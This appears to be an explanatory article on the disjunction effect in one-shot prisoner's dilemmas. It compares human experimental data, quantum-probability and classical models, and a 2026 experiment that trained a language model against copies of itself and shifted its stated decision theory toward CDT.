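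|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky | 97 | 84 | 63 |
| Croson | 67 | 32 | 30 |
| Li and Taplin | 83 | 66 | 60 |
| Busemeyer and colleagues | 91 | 84 | 66 |

In Shafir and Tversky's study, 37 per cent cooperated without knowing the co-player's choice. Only 3 per cent cooperated after learning that the co-player had defected, and 16 per cent after learning that the co-player had cooperated. At most 19 per cent therefore cooperated in at least one of these two cases, so at least 18 per cent cooperated only when they did not know. The same calculation gives at least 9 per cent for Busemeyer and colleagues' study. The rates in Croson's study and in Li and Taplin's are compatible with nobody doing this. In Croson's study, 68 per cent cooperated after learning that the co-player had cooperated, which suggests that many wanted to return a favour.

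In their own experiment, Busemeyer and colleagues had 88 students play 18 dilemmas each, with six payoff tables under each of the three conditions. Unlike Shafir and Tversky, who let participants believe that their computer opponents were human, they told the students they were playing against computers. The students still cooperated more when they did not know the computer's choice. This is surprising if people reason evidentially only about other humans, though people may treat computers as if they were like-minded. Practice could also explain some of the difference if students defected more as they gained experience, because each payoff table appeared first with the computer's choice unknown.

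Shafir and Tversky found a similar pattern with a gamble that had an equal chance of winning $200 or losing $100. After one play, 69 per cent of those who knew they had won wanted to play again, as did 59 per cent of those who knew they had lost, but only 36 per cent of those who did not know the outcome. This experiment has no co-player, so evidence about a co-player cannot explain the pattern. Shafir and Tversky's own explanation, that people under uncertainty often fail to think through each possibility, applies to both experiments.

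### The quantum-probability account

Busemeyer and Pothos take these results to violate the law of total probability, because players defected 63 per cent of the time when they did not know the co-player's choice, which is below the range of 84 to 97 per cent when they did.

They propose using the mathematics of quantum theory, without supposing that the brain is a quantum computer. In their model, each combination of the player's forecast and the player's act has a number called an amplitude, and the square of its size is the probability of that combination. Learning the co-player's choice removes the amplitudes for the other forecast. A player who has not learned it is in a "superposition" of the two forecasts, without definitely predicting either choice. As the player deliberates, the payoffs shift the amplitudes towards defecting, while social projection shifts them towards combinations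 in which the two choices match.

The model adds amplitudes before squaring them, so the result includes an interference term, which can be negative. If the two forecasts have equal weight, the ordinary average for Shafir and Tversky's participants is 90.5 per cent, so the interference term must be −27.5 percentage points. In the 2006 version of the model, the term disappears without the tendency to match forecasts and acts. The account is therefore a way of calculating the effects of projection rather than an alternative to it.

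The 2006 model has four adjustable parameters. Busemeyer and colleagues chose values that give rates of 88, 81 and 69 per cent, close to the students' rates of 91, 84 and 66 per cent. This is weak support for the model because it has more parameters than there are rates to fit, and they acknowledged that they had too little data for a rigorous test. Busemeyer and Pothos later cited a comparison that favoured a quantum model over a classical one after allowing for flexibility, but they considered the general question open.

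However, the law relates only the choices of people with the same information. If pairs form at random, about 63 per cent of players who do not know the co-player's choice defect, whether the co-player cooperates or defects, so their overall defection rate is also 63 per cent, as the law requires.

*Quantum-like Description of Probabilistic Data from Shafir-Tversky Experiments* (2007), which itself favours a quantum-like model, also observes that the probabilities come from different contexts. *On Universality of Classical Probability with Contextually Labeled Random Variables* (2017) reports Busemeyer's 2018 clarification that he and his colleagues use "violation" to mean that an event's probability can depend on which other events the experimenters record with it, not that the formula fails. So the results do not refute classical probability, and the quantum model is justified only if it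 predicts behaviour better than classical models do.

Classical probability models can produce the same pattern. *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability* (2026) describes earlier models that add hidden variables or more realistic steps to the decision process. *A Resource-Rational Mechanistic Approach to One-shot Non-cooperative Games* (Nobandegani, Castanheira and colleagues, 2019) suggests that players imagine only a few possible outcomes before choosing. In this model, a player who knows nothing about the co-player treats the co-player's two choices as equally likely, and may compare a good outcome of cooperating with a bad outcome of defecting.

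With the payoffs of 85, 75, 30 and 25, there are four such comparisons. Cooperating wins only when the player compares the 75 from mutual cooperation with the 30 from mutual defection, a difference of 45. Defecting wins the other three, by 10, 60 and 5. In the model, larger differences come to mind more often. If how often they come to mind is proportional to their size, the player cooperates with probability 45/120, or about 37 per cent, as in Shafir and Tversky's study. Once the player knows the co-player's choice, only comparisons that favour defecting remain. A player who doesn't know it can compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection, as an evidential reasoner with a twin would, without expecting the choices to match.

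### Language models playing against copies

Experimenters can make two language models much more alike than two people. In 2026, researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a model from Moonshot AI, on one-shot dilemmas against a copy of itself. The copies had the same weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) and received the same prompt, so they had the same probability of cooperating. But each produced its answer separately, with some randomness, so they did not always make the same choice.

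Each player received 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector received 2 and a lone cooperator −1. These are the standard payoffs minus 1, so the evidential thresholds are unchanged. In some versions, a lone defector received 10 instead. The 32 prompts never used words such as "prisoner" or "cooperate". One was about two captains fishing the same lake, and another asked for a haiku, where mentioning a river counted as cooperation.

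For each prompt, the researchers generated 16 answers at a time and scored each by the average points it would earn against the other 15. Training then made answers with above-average scores more likely. Within a group, answers that defect score higher than answers that cooperate, as in any population with random pairing.

The training lasted 70 steps. In sample answers to a prompt about two market stalls, Kimi at first kept its price high because it expected its copy to do the same. By the last step, it argued from dominance and cut its price. It also became 3.4 times as likely, over 1,000 samples, to name CDT as the correct decision theory. When asked 20 times whether cooperating in a twin dilemma was irrational, it never answered yes before training but did so 18 times afterwards. The researchers also tested it on 130 questions from a benchmark that Caspar Oesterheld and others released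 in 2024. Twenty-four answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two changed the other way.

This shows that training can change a model's views on decision theory, but not that the new views are better. The scoring compared separately generated answers from the same model, so defecting earned more no matter how often the model cooperated. The scoring could have this effect only because the copies sometimes gave different answers. If all 16 answers had matched, they would have scored the same, and training would have favoured none of them. Some of Kimi's early reasoning wrongly assumed that identical copies must give identical answers.

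Kimi's earlier cooperation also doesn't show that it followed EDT. When it rejected CDT, it mostly favoured theories such as functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were deciding the output of the reasoning it shares with its copy. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory as correct in all 100 attempts.

The versions with a temptation payoff of 10 are harder to interpret, because always cooperating is not the best shared policy. If both copies cooperate with probability θ, each expects 9θ − 8θ² points. This peaks at about 2.5 points when θ is 9/16, compared with 1 point if both always cooperate. Some defection in these versions is therefore compatible with choosing a policy for both copies.
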